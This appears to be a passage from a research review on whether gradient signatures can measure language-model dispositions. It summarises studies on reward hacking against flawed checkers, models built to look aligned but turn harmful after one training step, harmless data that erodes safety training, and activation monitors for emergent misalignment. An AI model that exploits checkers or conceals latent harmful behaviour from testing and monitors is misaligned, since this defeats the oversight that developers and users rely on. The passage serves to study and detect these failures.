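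Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, made a comparison closer to dispositions. A small student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers and trained only on scores from a judge model with a favourite animal. Kim and Choi compared students whose judges had different favourites. They measured likelihood as the log-probability of one animal's name minus that of the other, averaged over 40 fixed answer templates.

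This measure shifted in 24 of the 46 usable combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair, nearly always towards the judge's favourite, and 18 of the shifts passed a stricter test. In 12 combinations, Kim and Choi also asked the student to choose between the two animals and sampled its answers. The choices shifted in only two of these, and neither shift remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Limited statistical power explains some of this gap, because a typical shift changed the ratio of the two names' probabilities by about 7%, which would alter few sampled answers.

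But the size of the shift doesn't fully determine whether the model's choice changes. For one student, the shift for sloths and lemurs was twice as large as the shift for warblers and slugs, yet only the choice between warblers and slugs changed. Kim and Choi traced the difference to the form of the name. The shift extended to the capitalized singular that opens a direct answer for warblers and slugs, but not for sloths and lemurs, where the lowercase form moved in the opposite direction. So even a one-word response can use a different form of the word from the one the model would write.

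### Text the model would not have begun

The gradient on a longer response also depends on how the model continues an opening it would rarely write. Suppose a response begins "What a wonderful poem" and continues with more praise, and a blunt model gives the first token a probability of 0.001. Once that token is in the context, praise is the natural continuation, so the model might give each of the next nine tokens a probability of 0.9, as a flattering model could too. The first token adds 6.9 to the loss and the other nine add 0.9 in total. But the nine tokens' factors of 1 − p in the gradient sum to 0.9, almost as much as the first token's.

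Text that a model did not generate is called off-policy, and some models process it differently from their own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave every model all the replies and measured the entropy of its predictions. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own replies. In a separate test on one model, they replaced the assistant's side of a conversation with another model's text. The model then represented its surprise and uncertainty in directions nearly orthogonal to those it used for its own text. The gradient at each layer depends on these internal representations, so it probably changes as well.

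This complicates comparisons between models. The entropy difference was almost absent in models of about two billion parameters and grew to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats (units of entropy based on the natural logarithm) at about 70 billion. The base models that G. and Lindsey tested did not show it. In one model family, it appeared with the first stage of instruction tuning, then spread and widened. The same foreign response is therefore a more unusual input for a large chat model than for a small one or a base model, whatever their dispositions.

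A model can also abandon a response it did not write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, then inserted text arguing for the option a model normally rejects. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 continued a passage praising blockbusters and then wrote that it leaned towards indie games. When the inserted text was reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference 49% of the time. The model cannot reverse itself this way in a fixed response, because the researcher chose every token.

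The effect of training on a text also depends on how unlikely the text is under the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) used five models to write obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, and ranked the answers by how unlikely each was under the model to be trained. Training on the less likely answers produced more conditional misalignment, which is misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. All the answers expressed roughly the same behaviour, so the effect of a training step must depend on more than the behaviour in the text.

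*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) bounds the gap between a quantity's average over fixed responses and its average over the model's own responses. If the quantity lies between −1 and 1, like the cosine similarity between a response's gradient and a trait direction, the two averages differ by at most twice the total variation distance between the two response distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. For a single fixed response that the model generates with probability p, it equals 1 − p. If p is 0.001, the bound is 1.998, just below the maximum possible difference of 2. The bound therefore rules out almost nothing, although the actual gap may be much smaller.

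### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer a is then a sum over all possible reasoning texts z:

P(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(a | x, z)

A fixed answer placed directly after the prompt skips the reasoning z. Suppose a model judging a poem would flatter with probability 0.6 if it answered at once. When it reasons first, it concludes 95% of the time that the poem is mediocre, and then flatters with probability 0.02. In the other 5% of cases, it flatters with probability 0.9. It therefore flatters in about 6% of its actual replies, about a tenth of the rate when it answers at once. Reasoning can also change the results of real evaluations. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) put questions from the World Values Survey to several models and reached different conclusions about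 their values depending on whether the models answered directly or reasoned first.

The research group EleutherAI tested whether reasoning written in advance could reveal a tendency towards reward hacking before the behaviour became common. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, n ordinary samples almost always give an estimate of zero. EleutherAI therefore used importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where the behaviour is more common and then corrects for the difference.

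The subject was GPT-OSS-20b, which the researchers fine-tuned on programming solutions that exploited flawed automatic checkers. They saved checkpoints along the way and tested them on kinds of exploit that were not in the training data. To get suitable reasoning, they fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on exploits with no reasoning attached. They then let the donor reason, gave the first few words of its reasoning to the subject, and let the subject finish. Each successful exploit counts with the weight

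p(prefix) / q(prefix)

where p is the subject's probability for the prefix and q is the donor's. For example, if the subject would write a prefix once in a million times and the donor writes it once in a hundred, each exploit that follows counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

An unnatural prefix may produce exploits, but this weight makes them count for almost nothing, so the prefixes have to be natural to the subject. EleutherAI compared the donor's reasoning with reasoning from a fine-tuned model of another family (Qwen 3 8B) and from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to write a plausible route to the exploit.

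| Source of reasoning | Log-probability of first 5 words | Exploit rate after 5 words | Exploit rate after 100 words | AUC for predicting exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor copy | −15.8 | 4.1% | 18.6% | 1.00 |
| Other family | −44.5 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 0.82 |
| Claude | −28.8 | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.52 |
| None, fixed exploit | – | – | – | 0.45 |

Five words of reasoning from the donor led to exploits about as often as five words from the other family. But going by the average log-probabilities, the subject was about three trillion times less likely to write the other family's words than the donor's. The exploit rates and log-probabilities in the table come from the first checkpoint. The AUC measures how well the early trend in each estimate predicted which kinds of exploit would exceed a rate of 10% later in training.

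The last row is closest to a probe. EleutherAI measured the log-probability of example exploits placed directly after the prompt, and the trend in this measure had no predictive value. With an even earlier cutoff, the trend's AUC was 0.50, while the AUC with the donor's reasoning was already 0.90. The result concerns loss, not gradients, and it rests on only six positive and ten negative cases, so an uninformative score would often have an AUC 0.15 away from 0.5. EleutherAI also acknowledges that eight of the negatives were easy to tell apart because they came from models trained on unrelated data.

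Even natural prefixes gave poor estimates of how often the subject would exploit a checker. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 0.000000003, while the measured rate was 0.00029. Late in training, some estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability. The early estimates failed because prefixes about cheating missed the most common route to the behaviour. At an early checkpoint, 62.5% of the subject's exploits followed reasoning with no exploit-related words, so the model seems to have stumbled into them. The share was 16.7% at a later checkpoint. A fixed response with deliberate reasoning written into it could miss this route in the same way.

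### The same outputs before one training step

So far the models have differed in wording or reasoning. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that two models can give identical outputs to every input and still behave very differently after a single gradient step. They use the freedom that makes gradients hard to compare between models. Two consecutive linear layers compute W₂W₁x, and inserting an invertible matrix A gives

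(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The choice of A changes the gradients but not the outputs. In the smallest case, each layer has one weight and the model computes w₂w₁x. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same outputs as setting w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. If both models are trained for one step to output 2 when x is 1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, the first model's output rises from 1 to 1.21 and the second's rises to 11.0.

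With many neurons, A can also determine which answers change. Bakman and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, some model matches an aligned model on every input but gives a forbidden answer after one training step. Such a model exists for any set of forbidden answers and any training data, including harmless data. No amount of output testing can rule this out. In a short summary of the work, they add that a hidden layer of h neurons can conceal up to h − 1 forbidden answers.

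They also built such models by a different method, training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to behave well with its current parameters and badly after one training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples. On the harmful requests in AdvBench, this fragile model gave safe answers 95% of the time before the step and 9% afterwards, while the original model stayed at 97%. A step on different examples from the same dataset had nearly the same effect, but a step on mathematics problems left the fragile model at 92%. Unlike the pairs in the proof, the fragile and original models had different outputs, so thorough testing might have distinguished them.

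Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, and one of them calls this unlikely in the forum post *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*.

### A latent tendency or ease of change

The result supports two interpretations of a gradient signature. The first is that gradients are valuable because they contain information that outputs lack, so a signature might reveal a tendency that doesn't show in the model's answers. The second is that a signature measures how easily a model would change, which is different from what it does now.

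The second reading fits the mathematics better for the size of the gradient. A small gradient step with learning rate α lowers the loss on a response by about α‖g‖², where g is the gradient of that loss. So ‖g‖² is the rate at which the model would start to learn the response. It is large if the model assigns the response a low probability, but also if the parameters make the response easy to learn, as in the model with weights of 10 and 0.1.

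Kim and Choi found some evidence that gradients predict how a model's preferences change in training. Before training, they measured how closely the gradients of the texts a judge favoured aligned with the gradient of the student's preference for an animal. Across 48 combinations of judge and animal pair, this alignment correlated at 0.65 with how far the preference later moved. But gradients from the start of training did not predict how individual runs would end, because the alignment changed as the student learned.

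Even as a test for hidden fragility, a signature computed only from harmful responses would be incomplete. To first order, a gradient step of size α on harmless data changes the loss on a harmful response by −α g(harmless) · g(harmful), where g is the gradient of the loss. The danger therefore depends on the dot product of the two gradients, so a researcher would need to compute both.

Two experiments could separate the readings:

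- Find models with the same loss on the probes and the same rate of generated flattery, but different signatures. Test them without changing their parameters, on new prompts, in long conversations and under pressure from the user. Then fine-tune each on the same few flattering examples and count the steps until it flatters half the time. A signature that predicts the first result reflects a latent tendency. One that predicts only the second reflects ease of change.
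- Compare the signatures of fragile models with those of the originals, on requests where both behave alike. A measure of present behaviour should give the same reading for both, whereas a measure of susceptibility to training should separate them.

### Choosing better responses

The simplest remedy is to write several responses for each disposition, but the result depends on how the researcher combines them. If a third model, C, in the earlier example used each refusal 45% of the time and complied 10% of the time, all three models would refuse equally often.

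| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the probe's refusal | 0.13 | 3.91 | 0.80 |
| Average loss over both refusals | 2.02 | 2.02 | 0.80 |
| Loss on the summed probability | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Log-odds of the probe's refusal against complying | 2.17 | −1.61 | 1.50 |

Averaging the losses makes A and B look alike, but it gives both a higher loss for favouring one wording. Adding the probabilities before taking the logarithm gives all three models the same value. The corresponding gradient weights each response by its probability under the model. With real responses, the sum would still leave out nearly all the ways to refuse. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls probability outside the meanings a researcher has listed "unexpressed mass". Recording the probability outside the listed wordings in a similar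 way would show how little of the disposition the probes cover.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, scored eight models by the log-probabilities they assigned to five candidate replies to each of 104 real questions. Earlier research had linked the replies to values and personality traits using ratings from 681 people. The models' rankings of values from these scores correlated with those from questionnaires at only about 0.3 on average, whereas two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 with each other. Replies linked to the same trait also got inconsistent scores, which is a reason to distrust any single reply as a measure of a trait.

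Their check on whether the replies were realistic is worth copying. For each question, they sampled ten replies from the model and ranked them together with the five candidates by log-probability. The best candidate had a median rank of 4 out of 15. That median would have been 2 if the candidates had been as likely as the model's own replies, so the candidates were somewhat unusual for the models, but not extremely so.

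Sampling the responses from each model avoids off-policy text. The researcher has to sort the samples by behaviour first, because the average gradient over all of a model's own text is zero. The average over its refusals alone estimates the gradient of log P(R), where P(R) is the probability that the model refuses. However, each model then receives different text, so differences in wording also produce differences between signatures. If a model flatters once in 10,000 replies, collecting a few flattering replies would take tens of thousands of samples. Sorting the samples already shows how often the model flatters, so the gradient would have to provide information beyond that frequency to be useful.

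A compromise is to collect responses from every model in the study and give all of them to each model, as G. and Lindsey did to measure entropy. Every model then receives the same text, including some of its own, and the researcher can check whether the models rank in the same order on text from each source. This adds the source of the response as another factor in the crossed design for wordings and directly tests for the loss of signal that occurred when Qwen and Mistral received each other's answers.

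Subtracting the result for one response from the result for its pair removes the effects they share. If a flattering and a candid reply are equally unlike the model's own style, much of the effect of unfamiliar text should cancel, provided the researcher computes the quantity of interest for each reply before subtracting. Shared effects can be large. When Kim and Choi compared pairs of training runs, the movement common to both runs varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the part due to the judge's favourite animal. But pairing does not correct for unrepresentative wording. In the last row of the table, B seems to prefer complying to refusing because the pair contains a refusal that B hardly ever uses.

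## Studies that check gradients against generated behaviour

Researchers have checked gradients against generated behaviour in two kinds of experiment. In the first, they use the gradient of a response to try to tell how the model arrived at it. In the second, they use gradients to choose or change what a model learns, then test how the trained model behaves.

### Detecting reward hacks with GRIFT

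A model that learns from automatically checked answers can earn its reward by exploiting a flaw while its written reasoning looks sound. Wang and colleagues built GRIFT (Gradient Fingerprint) to detect such responses. In their mathematics and programming tasks, they hid a hint to the answer in the prompt, for instance as a problem ID. Their logic task used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing.

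GRIFT works on responses that one checkpoint has generated:

1. Compare each layer's hidden states with those of the layer before, and keep the five layers where they differ most.
2. Attach LoRA adapters of rank 32 to the attention matrices in those layers, and compute the gradient of the response's summed loss with respect to the adapters.
3. Project the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix and scale it to length one.
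4. Sort the gradients into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each gradient to the nearer of two centres.
5. Have a language model (GPT-5.3) label the 16 responses nearest each centre. The cluster with more genuine solutions counts as genuine, and the other as hacking.

A response's score then depends on how close its gradient is to each centre.

Wang and colleagues identified hacks among the mathematics and programming responses by swapping the correct hint for an incorrect one. They counted the original response as genuine if the model still solved the problem, and as a hack if it failed. For logic, they used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning was valid.

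The study compared GRIFT with two other detectors. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points and makes the model answer, because a model that needs little of its reasoning to answer correctly has probably used a shortcut. The other detector is a text monitor, a Qwen2.5 model that reads the problem and the response.

| Task | GRIFT, F1 | TRACE, F1 | Text monitor, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |
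| Programming | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.10 |
| Mathematics, first three checkpoints | 0.67 to 0.77 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

These scores are hard to interpret because F1 depends on which class counts as positive. At one logic checkpoint, 201 of 248 responses were hacks. Labelling every response a hack would score 0.90 with hacks as the positive class, while guessing at random would score about 0.27 with genuine responses as the positive class. The make-up of the clusters is clearer evidence. At the second mathematics checkpoint, 82% of responses in the genuine cluster passed the hint test, compared with 34% in the hacking cluster. For programming, the figures were about 55% and 9%.

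GRIFT stopped working in mathematics once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, and its F1 fell to 0.16. Wang and colleagues explain that k-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, so it splits a very uneven set in the wrong place. This would be a serious problem for measuring dispositions, because the method fails on the models that hack most, though Wang and colleagues consider it minor because early detection is more useful. GRIFT also finds new clusters at every checkpoint, so its score compares a response only with others from the same checkpoint and doesn't measure the checkpoint itself.

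### Length, style and difficulty

On the logic task, selecting five layers instead of using adapters in every layer raised GRIFT's F1 by 4 to 10 points and cut its running time from 10.2 to 2.8 minutes. In mathematics, using four clusters instead of two lowered F1 from 0.75 to 0.63.

Length doesn't seem to explain the results. In the logic task, hacks averaged 441 words at the first checkpoint and genuine responses 431, while in mathematics the longer group changed from one checkpoint to the next. The average gradient norms were also similar, and scaling removes any difference between them. To test whether the general content of the text was enough to separate hacks from genuine responses, Wang and colleagues clustered text embeddings instead of gradients. This gave an F1 of 0.58 in mathematics, compared with 0.76 or 0.77 for GRIFT at the same two checkpoints. They did not match responses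 for style, so a difference in style that embeddings represent poorly could still contribute.

Problem difficulty is a more serious rival explanation. Under the hint test, a correct answer counts as a hack if the model fails the same problem when the hint is wrong. Hacks therefore occur mainly on problems that are too hard for the model, and a gradient that reflected difficulty would separate hacks from non-hacks without detecting use of the hint. Comparing responses to the same problem, some that used the hint and some that didn't, would remove the difference in difficulty.

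GRIFT takes gradients only on text the model generated, so these results support gradients as a signal of how a model produced a response, but not as a measure based on fixed responses. The experiments don't show whether gradients on the same hacked solution would differ recognizably between a model that hacks and one that never does.

Wang and colleagues also used GRIFT to choose training data. They stopped training before hacking became dominant, sampled correct answers from the model, and fine-tuned it on those that GRIFT scored as genuine. The table shows accuracy when hints could not help or, for logic, accuracy on the test set.

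| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random correct answers | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

The test sets were small. GRIFT's lead over TRACE was about nine problems out of 440 in mathematics, 21 out of 271 in programming and seven out of 230 in logic, so only the programming result is a clear improvement.

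### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues applied the same idea to safety on a much larger scale. They took 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to compute a compressed gradient for each. They compared these gradients with those of 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 most similar to the unsafe responses. They called the remainder SafeTulu.

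To test the result, they fine-tuned several models and measured how often each produced harmful answers under an automated attack. The table gives averages over three training runs, with standard errors of at most 2.6 points.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
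| Text judge's worst 20% removed | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

A second attack, spread over several turns of conversation, succeeded 3 to 7 points less often against models trained on SafeTulu than against models trained on the full dataset. The two groups mostly had similar scores on mathematics, coding and medical questions.

Removing 20% happened to suit the gradient method better than the judge. When Reddy and colleagues varied the share removed for Llama 3.2 1B, the judge's lowest attack success rate was 35.0%, with 10% removed. The gradient method's lowest was 30.3%, with 20% removed, so it still did better, but by about half the margin in the table. Its rate rose to 39.0% when 40% was removed.

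The removed examples show why similarity to unsafe text can be a poor measure of unsafe behaviour. The method discarded about 40% of the examples in two subsets of safety training data, twice the overall rate. One discarded example was a plain refusal of a harmful request. Its gradient presumably resembled those of unsafe responses because it concerned similar subjects, although the behaviour was the opposite. Such mistakes are acceptable in a filter if removing the other discarded examples helps enough, but a test of dispositions that made the same mistake would count a refusal as evidence of harmfulness.

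Length may also have contributed. In six of the 11 main subsets, the removed examples were at least 20% shorter than the ones kept, though in two they were longer. Removing random examples matched for length and subset would show how much of the improvement came from those two features.

### Lists and mathematics that weaken safety

The filter grew out of an earlier experiment with the opposite aim. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) looked for harmless examples that would weaken a model's safety training. The seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 initially gave harmful answers to none of 520 harmful requests. It gave them to 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and to 66.5% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples chosen by gradient. On another dataset, Dolly, the figures were 8.2% and 53.3%.

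The method took gradients over the first ten tokens of each response and normalized them. An example scored highly if its gradient resembled the average gradient of ten harmful answers and did not resemble the average gradient of refusals to the same requests. When He and colleagues scored examples only by similarity to harmful answers, the 100 highest-scoring Dolly examples led to a rate of 4.9% and the 100 lowest-scoring ones to 47.9%, the reverse of the intended order. Including the refusals corrected the order, with rates of 53.3% for the highest-scoring examples and 17.5% for the lowest.

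Subtracting one gradient of a pair from the other would remove from a signature the model's disposition, meaning which opening it favours now. The subtraction still suits choosing training data, because a researcher doing that only needs to know which change to the model would favour a harmful opening over a refusal.

Many of the selected examples had a recognizable format. When the harmful answers concerned illegal activities, 45 of the 100 Alpaca examples asked for a list. When they were hate speech, 32 were mathematics or unit conversions. He and colleagues then tested the formats directly:

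| 100 training examples from Alpaca | Harmful answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Random examples that ask for lists | 39.4% |
| Random mathematics examples | 56.3% |
| The random examples, with responses rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

The last row is the most informative because its prompts are the same as in the first row and its responses differ only in format. Format is therefore a real cause of the loss of safety, and the gradients correctly reflected it. He and colleagues suggest that training on lists may make a model more likely to start with "1." than with "I'm sorry". But a tendency to write lists does not by itself imply a disposition to cause harm, so the gradients' sensitivity to format would mislead a researcher comparing models.

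Finding the 100 most damaging examples was also easier than ranking a whole dataset. When Reddy and colleagues used this method to remove 20% of Tulu 3 (about 188,000 examples), attack success was 46.3% for Qwen and 49.0% for Olmo, about the same as with no filtering. For Llama 3.2 1B, it fell slightly, to 35.3%.

### Adding gradient directions to a model

Gradients can also change behaviour without any further training. In *Gradient Atoms*, Rosser (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on 5,000 examples of varied tasks and computed a gradient for each one. After correcting the gradients for curvature, Rosser looked for 500 directions, called atoms, that could be added together a few at a time to approximate any example's gradient. This method used no behaviour labels. Rosser then added five of the atoms to the model's parameters or subtracted them, at several strengths, and used simple text patterns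 to count each behaviour on 100 prompts.

| Behaviour | Unchanged model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 58% | 59% | 8% |
| Code blocks | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Yes/no answers | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| "Refusal" | 50% | 55% | 0% |

The increase in bulleted lists is the best evidence that an atom controls a specific behaviour. The decreases are weaker evidence, because a large enough change to the parameters could damage the model and suppress many behaviours at once. "Refusal" here means asking for missing input, such as when a user requests a correction but supplies no text, so the result has little to do with refusing harmful requests. With the refusal atom suppressed, the model replied "Okay" instead.

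Rosser also measured how similar the gradients were among the examples that used each atom most. The average cosine similarity was 0.647 for yes/no answers and 0.103 for bulleted lists, yet the bulleted-list atom had a far larger effect. A gradient direction that recurs consistently across examples may therefore have only a weak influence on what the model writes.

Most of the clearest atoms matched types of task, such as arithmetic or grammar correction, rather than subjects. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that answer format dominates the average gradient of a dataset. Rosser attributes the pattern in the atoms partly to the training data, which consisted of instructions for specific tasks, so more natural conversations might produce atoms closer to dispositions.

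### Predicting training versus measuring a disposition

These interventions show that the similarity of two gradients can predict the effect of training over many steps, not just one, and on the text a model generates as well as on its loss. Grant and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their work on the "evil" persona. When they forced the activation gradient to push towards evil during training, the model's evilness score reached 97.7 out of 100 even though the training data were normal. Forcing the gradient along a random direction had no such effect. (Pushing towards evil also made the answers much less coherent.)

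A prediction about training can point the opposite way from a model's present behaviour, however. Suppose that a model begins its reply to a harmful request either by complying, with probability p, or by refusing. At the output layer, the error vector for the compliant opening is (−(1 − p), 1 − p). Treating the two scores as the only parameters, a training step of size α on that opening lowers its loss by about

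2α(1 − p)²

The predicted effect is 1.92α for a safe model with p = 0.02 and 0.0008α for an unsafe one with p = 0.98. The text is dangerous training data only for the safe model, since the unsafe one has almost nothing left to learn from it. A researcher who read the predicted effect as a measure of harmfulness would rate the safe model about 2,400 times more harmful than the unsafe one.

SafeTulu's success across model families has a similar limitation. Gradients from one small Qwen model produced a filter that also worked for Llama and Olmo, so the ranking must reflect features of the data that affect many models similarly. Comparing models' dispositions requires the part of the gradient that differs between models.

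### Text judges and activations as alternatives

Besides the loss, gradients should be compared with text judges, which don't need access to the model, and with activations, which need only a forward pass.

GRIFT and SafeTulu both outperformed judges that read the text, but those judges were fairly weak. The judges compared with GRIFT had at most 72 billion parameters, and those compared with SafeTulu had eight billion. Wang and colleagues didn't use GPT-5 as the monitor because judging every response would cost too much, although GRIFT relied on GPT-5.3 to label its clusters. Even GPT-5.3 was misled on the programming task, where it labelled nearly all the sampled responses in the genuine cluster as genuine, though only 55% to 59% of the cluster passed the hint test. Gradients may therefore add something that a strong judge would miss, but a fair test would let GPT-5.3 read every response.

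Activations came closer to matching gradients. Wang and colleagues clustered hidden states from the same layers that GRIFT used and obtained F1 scores of 0.65, 0.66 and 0.61 at the first three mathematics checkpoints, compared with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.67 for gradients. A linear classifier they trained on the hidden states with labels scored only 0.49. A classifier with labels should do at least as well as clustering without them, so a better-trained one might narrow the gap with gradients.

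He and colleagues compared selecting examples by gradient with selecting them by final hidden state. The examples selected by hidden state led to slightly more harmful answers than those selected by gradient on Alpaca (71.0% against 66.5%), but fewer on Dolly (31.8% against 53.3%). On a set of school mathematics problems, hidden states ranked the examples in the wrong order. Their top 100 led to 18.3% harmful answers and their bottom 100 to 47.3%, compared with 53.4% and 19.4% for gradients. Gradients were more dependable across the three datasets, which makes sense when the goal is to predict the effect of training.

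Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found a more mixed pattern when they compared all three approaches on a behaviour that nobody had planted. During preference training (DPO), OLMo 2 7B had learned to comply with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. The researchers ranked the 378,341 preference pairs by their likely contribution to this behaviour, then repeated the training without the highest-ranked ones.

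Their "probe" is a direction in the activations, not a prompt with a fixed response. They ran harmful and harmless replies through the model as it was before preference training, and averaged the difference in activations over 150 prompts to get this direction. They compared it with the difference in activations between the preferred and rejected replies in each training pair. Their gradient method was LESS, adapted to preference data, and their text judge was GPT-5-mini, which rated toxicity.

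| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | – |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | $320 |
| Activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | $30 |
| Text judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | $500 |

The percentages are the share of harmful responses, which was 7.6% with no pairs removed. Gradients did better than activations when the fewest pairs were removed and much worse when the most were. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure the loss's local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for training examples unlike the target behaviour, whereas activations represent similarity in meaning more stably. Error from compressing the gradients to 8,192 numbers by projection may also have made their ranking less accurate.

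Removing random pairs gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%, which suggests that retraining alone can change the rate by a percentage point or more. The gap between gradients and activations at 12,000 pairs is therefore negligible, but the gap at 30,000 is probably real. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected replies instead of removing the pairs, gradients did much better than activations at 12,000 pairs (2.6% against 6.3%) but worse at 30,000 (2.5% against 1.7%).

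The costs cover only the ranking. Finding the 150 prompts required about 3.2 million generated responses, and the activation and gradient methods both used those prompts. The methods also disagreed about where the problem came from. Twenty language models had written the replies in the dataset, and according to the web version, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, each ranking singled out a different set of four as the worst contributors. (Goodfire is the interpretability company where Aranguri works.)

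### Monitoring checkpoints without gradients

These comparisons all rank texts. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a low-compute measure on checkpoints, which is closer to measuring a disposition than ranking texts is. They found directions in the activations for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and sycophancy, by comparing system prompts that encouraged each trait with prompts that discouraged it. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts, read its activations just before it would begin to answer, and recorded how far the average had moved along each direction since the start of fine-tuning. The method needs no response, so it avoids the problems of wording and length.

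For each of four models, one study trained a predictor on checkpoints from four datasets to estimate the share of misaligned answers, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. Of these, 217 counted as dangerous, meaning that more than 6% of their generated answers were misaligned.

| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
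| Size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Size of the weight change, by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of the weight change, total | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

The choice of directions and the kind of predictor both mattered. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. The best result came from a random forest, which combines many decision trees. A linear predictor using the same seven numbers as the forest missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones.

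Nghiem and colleagues also ran a matched control, which gradient studies have lacked. They fine-tuned pairs of models on the same prompts about extreme sports, one on dangerous advice and the other on harmless advice. The harmless training moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, so it was responding to more than the amount of fine-tuning.

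The monitor is less reliable outside the conditions it was calibrated for. The random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibration, and 16.4% of them after recalibration. The monitor also failed when fine-tuning started from an already misaligned model. This seriously limits its use for measuring dispositions, because it measures change from a starting point that the researcher has to know is safe.

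The study did not test gradients, and its result for training loss doesn't settle whether loss on a fixed response would do better. Training loss is measured on the data the model is currently learning, and it usually falls whether or not those data are harmful. But the loss on a fixed misaligned response should fall mainly when the model becomes more likely to write something like it. The comparisons in GRIFT, SafeTulu, He and colleagues, and Xiao and Aranguri also left out the loss on the text as a baseline.

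Repeating these fine-tuning runs would therefore be a good test of gradient signatures. Each model provides many checkpoints that share a base and have measured rates of misaligned answers, and the extreme-sports pairs control for the general effects of fine-tuning. A researcher could give every checkpoint the same fixed responses and record both the loss and the gradient. The gradient would be worth computing if adding it to the loss and the seven trait directions improved predictions of misalignment on datasets not used for calibration. The models that were already misaligned at the start would be an especially useful test, because a signature that measures a disposition shouldn't need a safe starting point.
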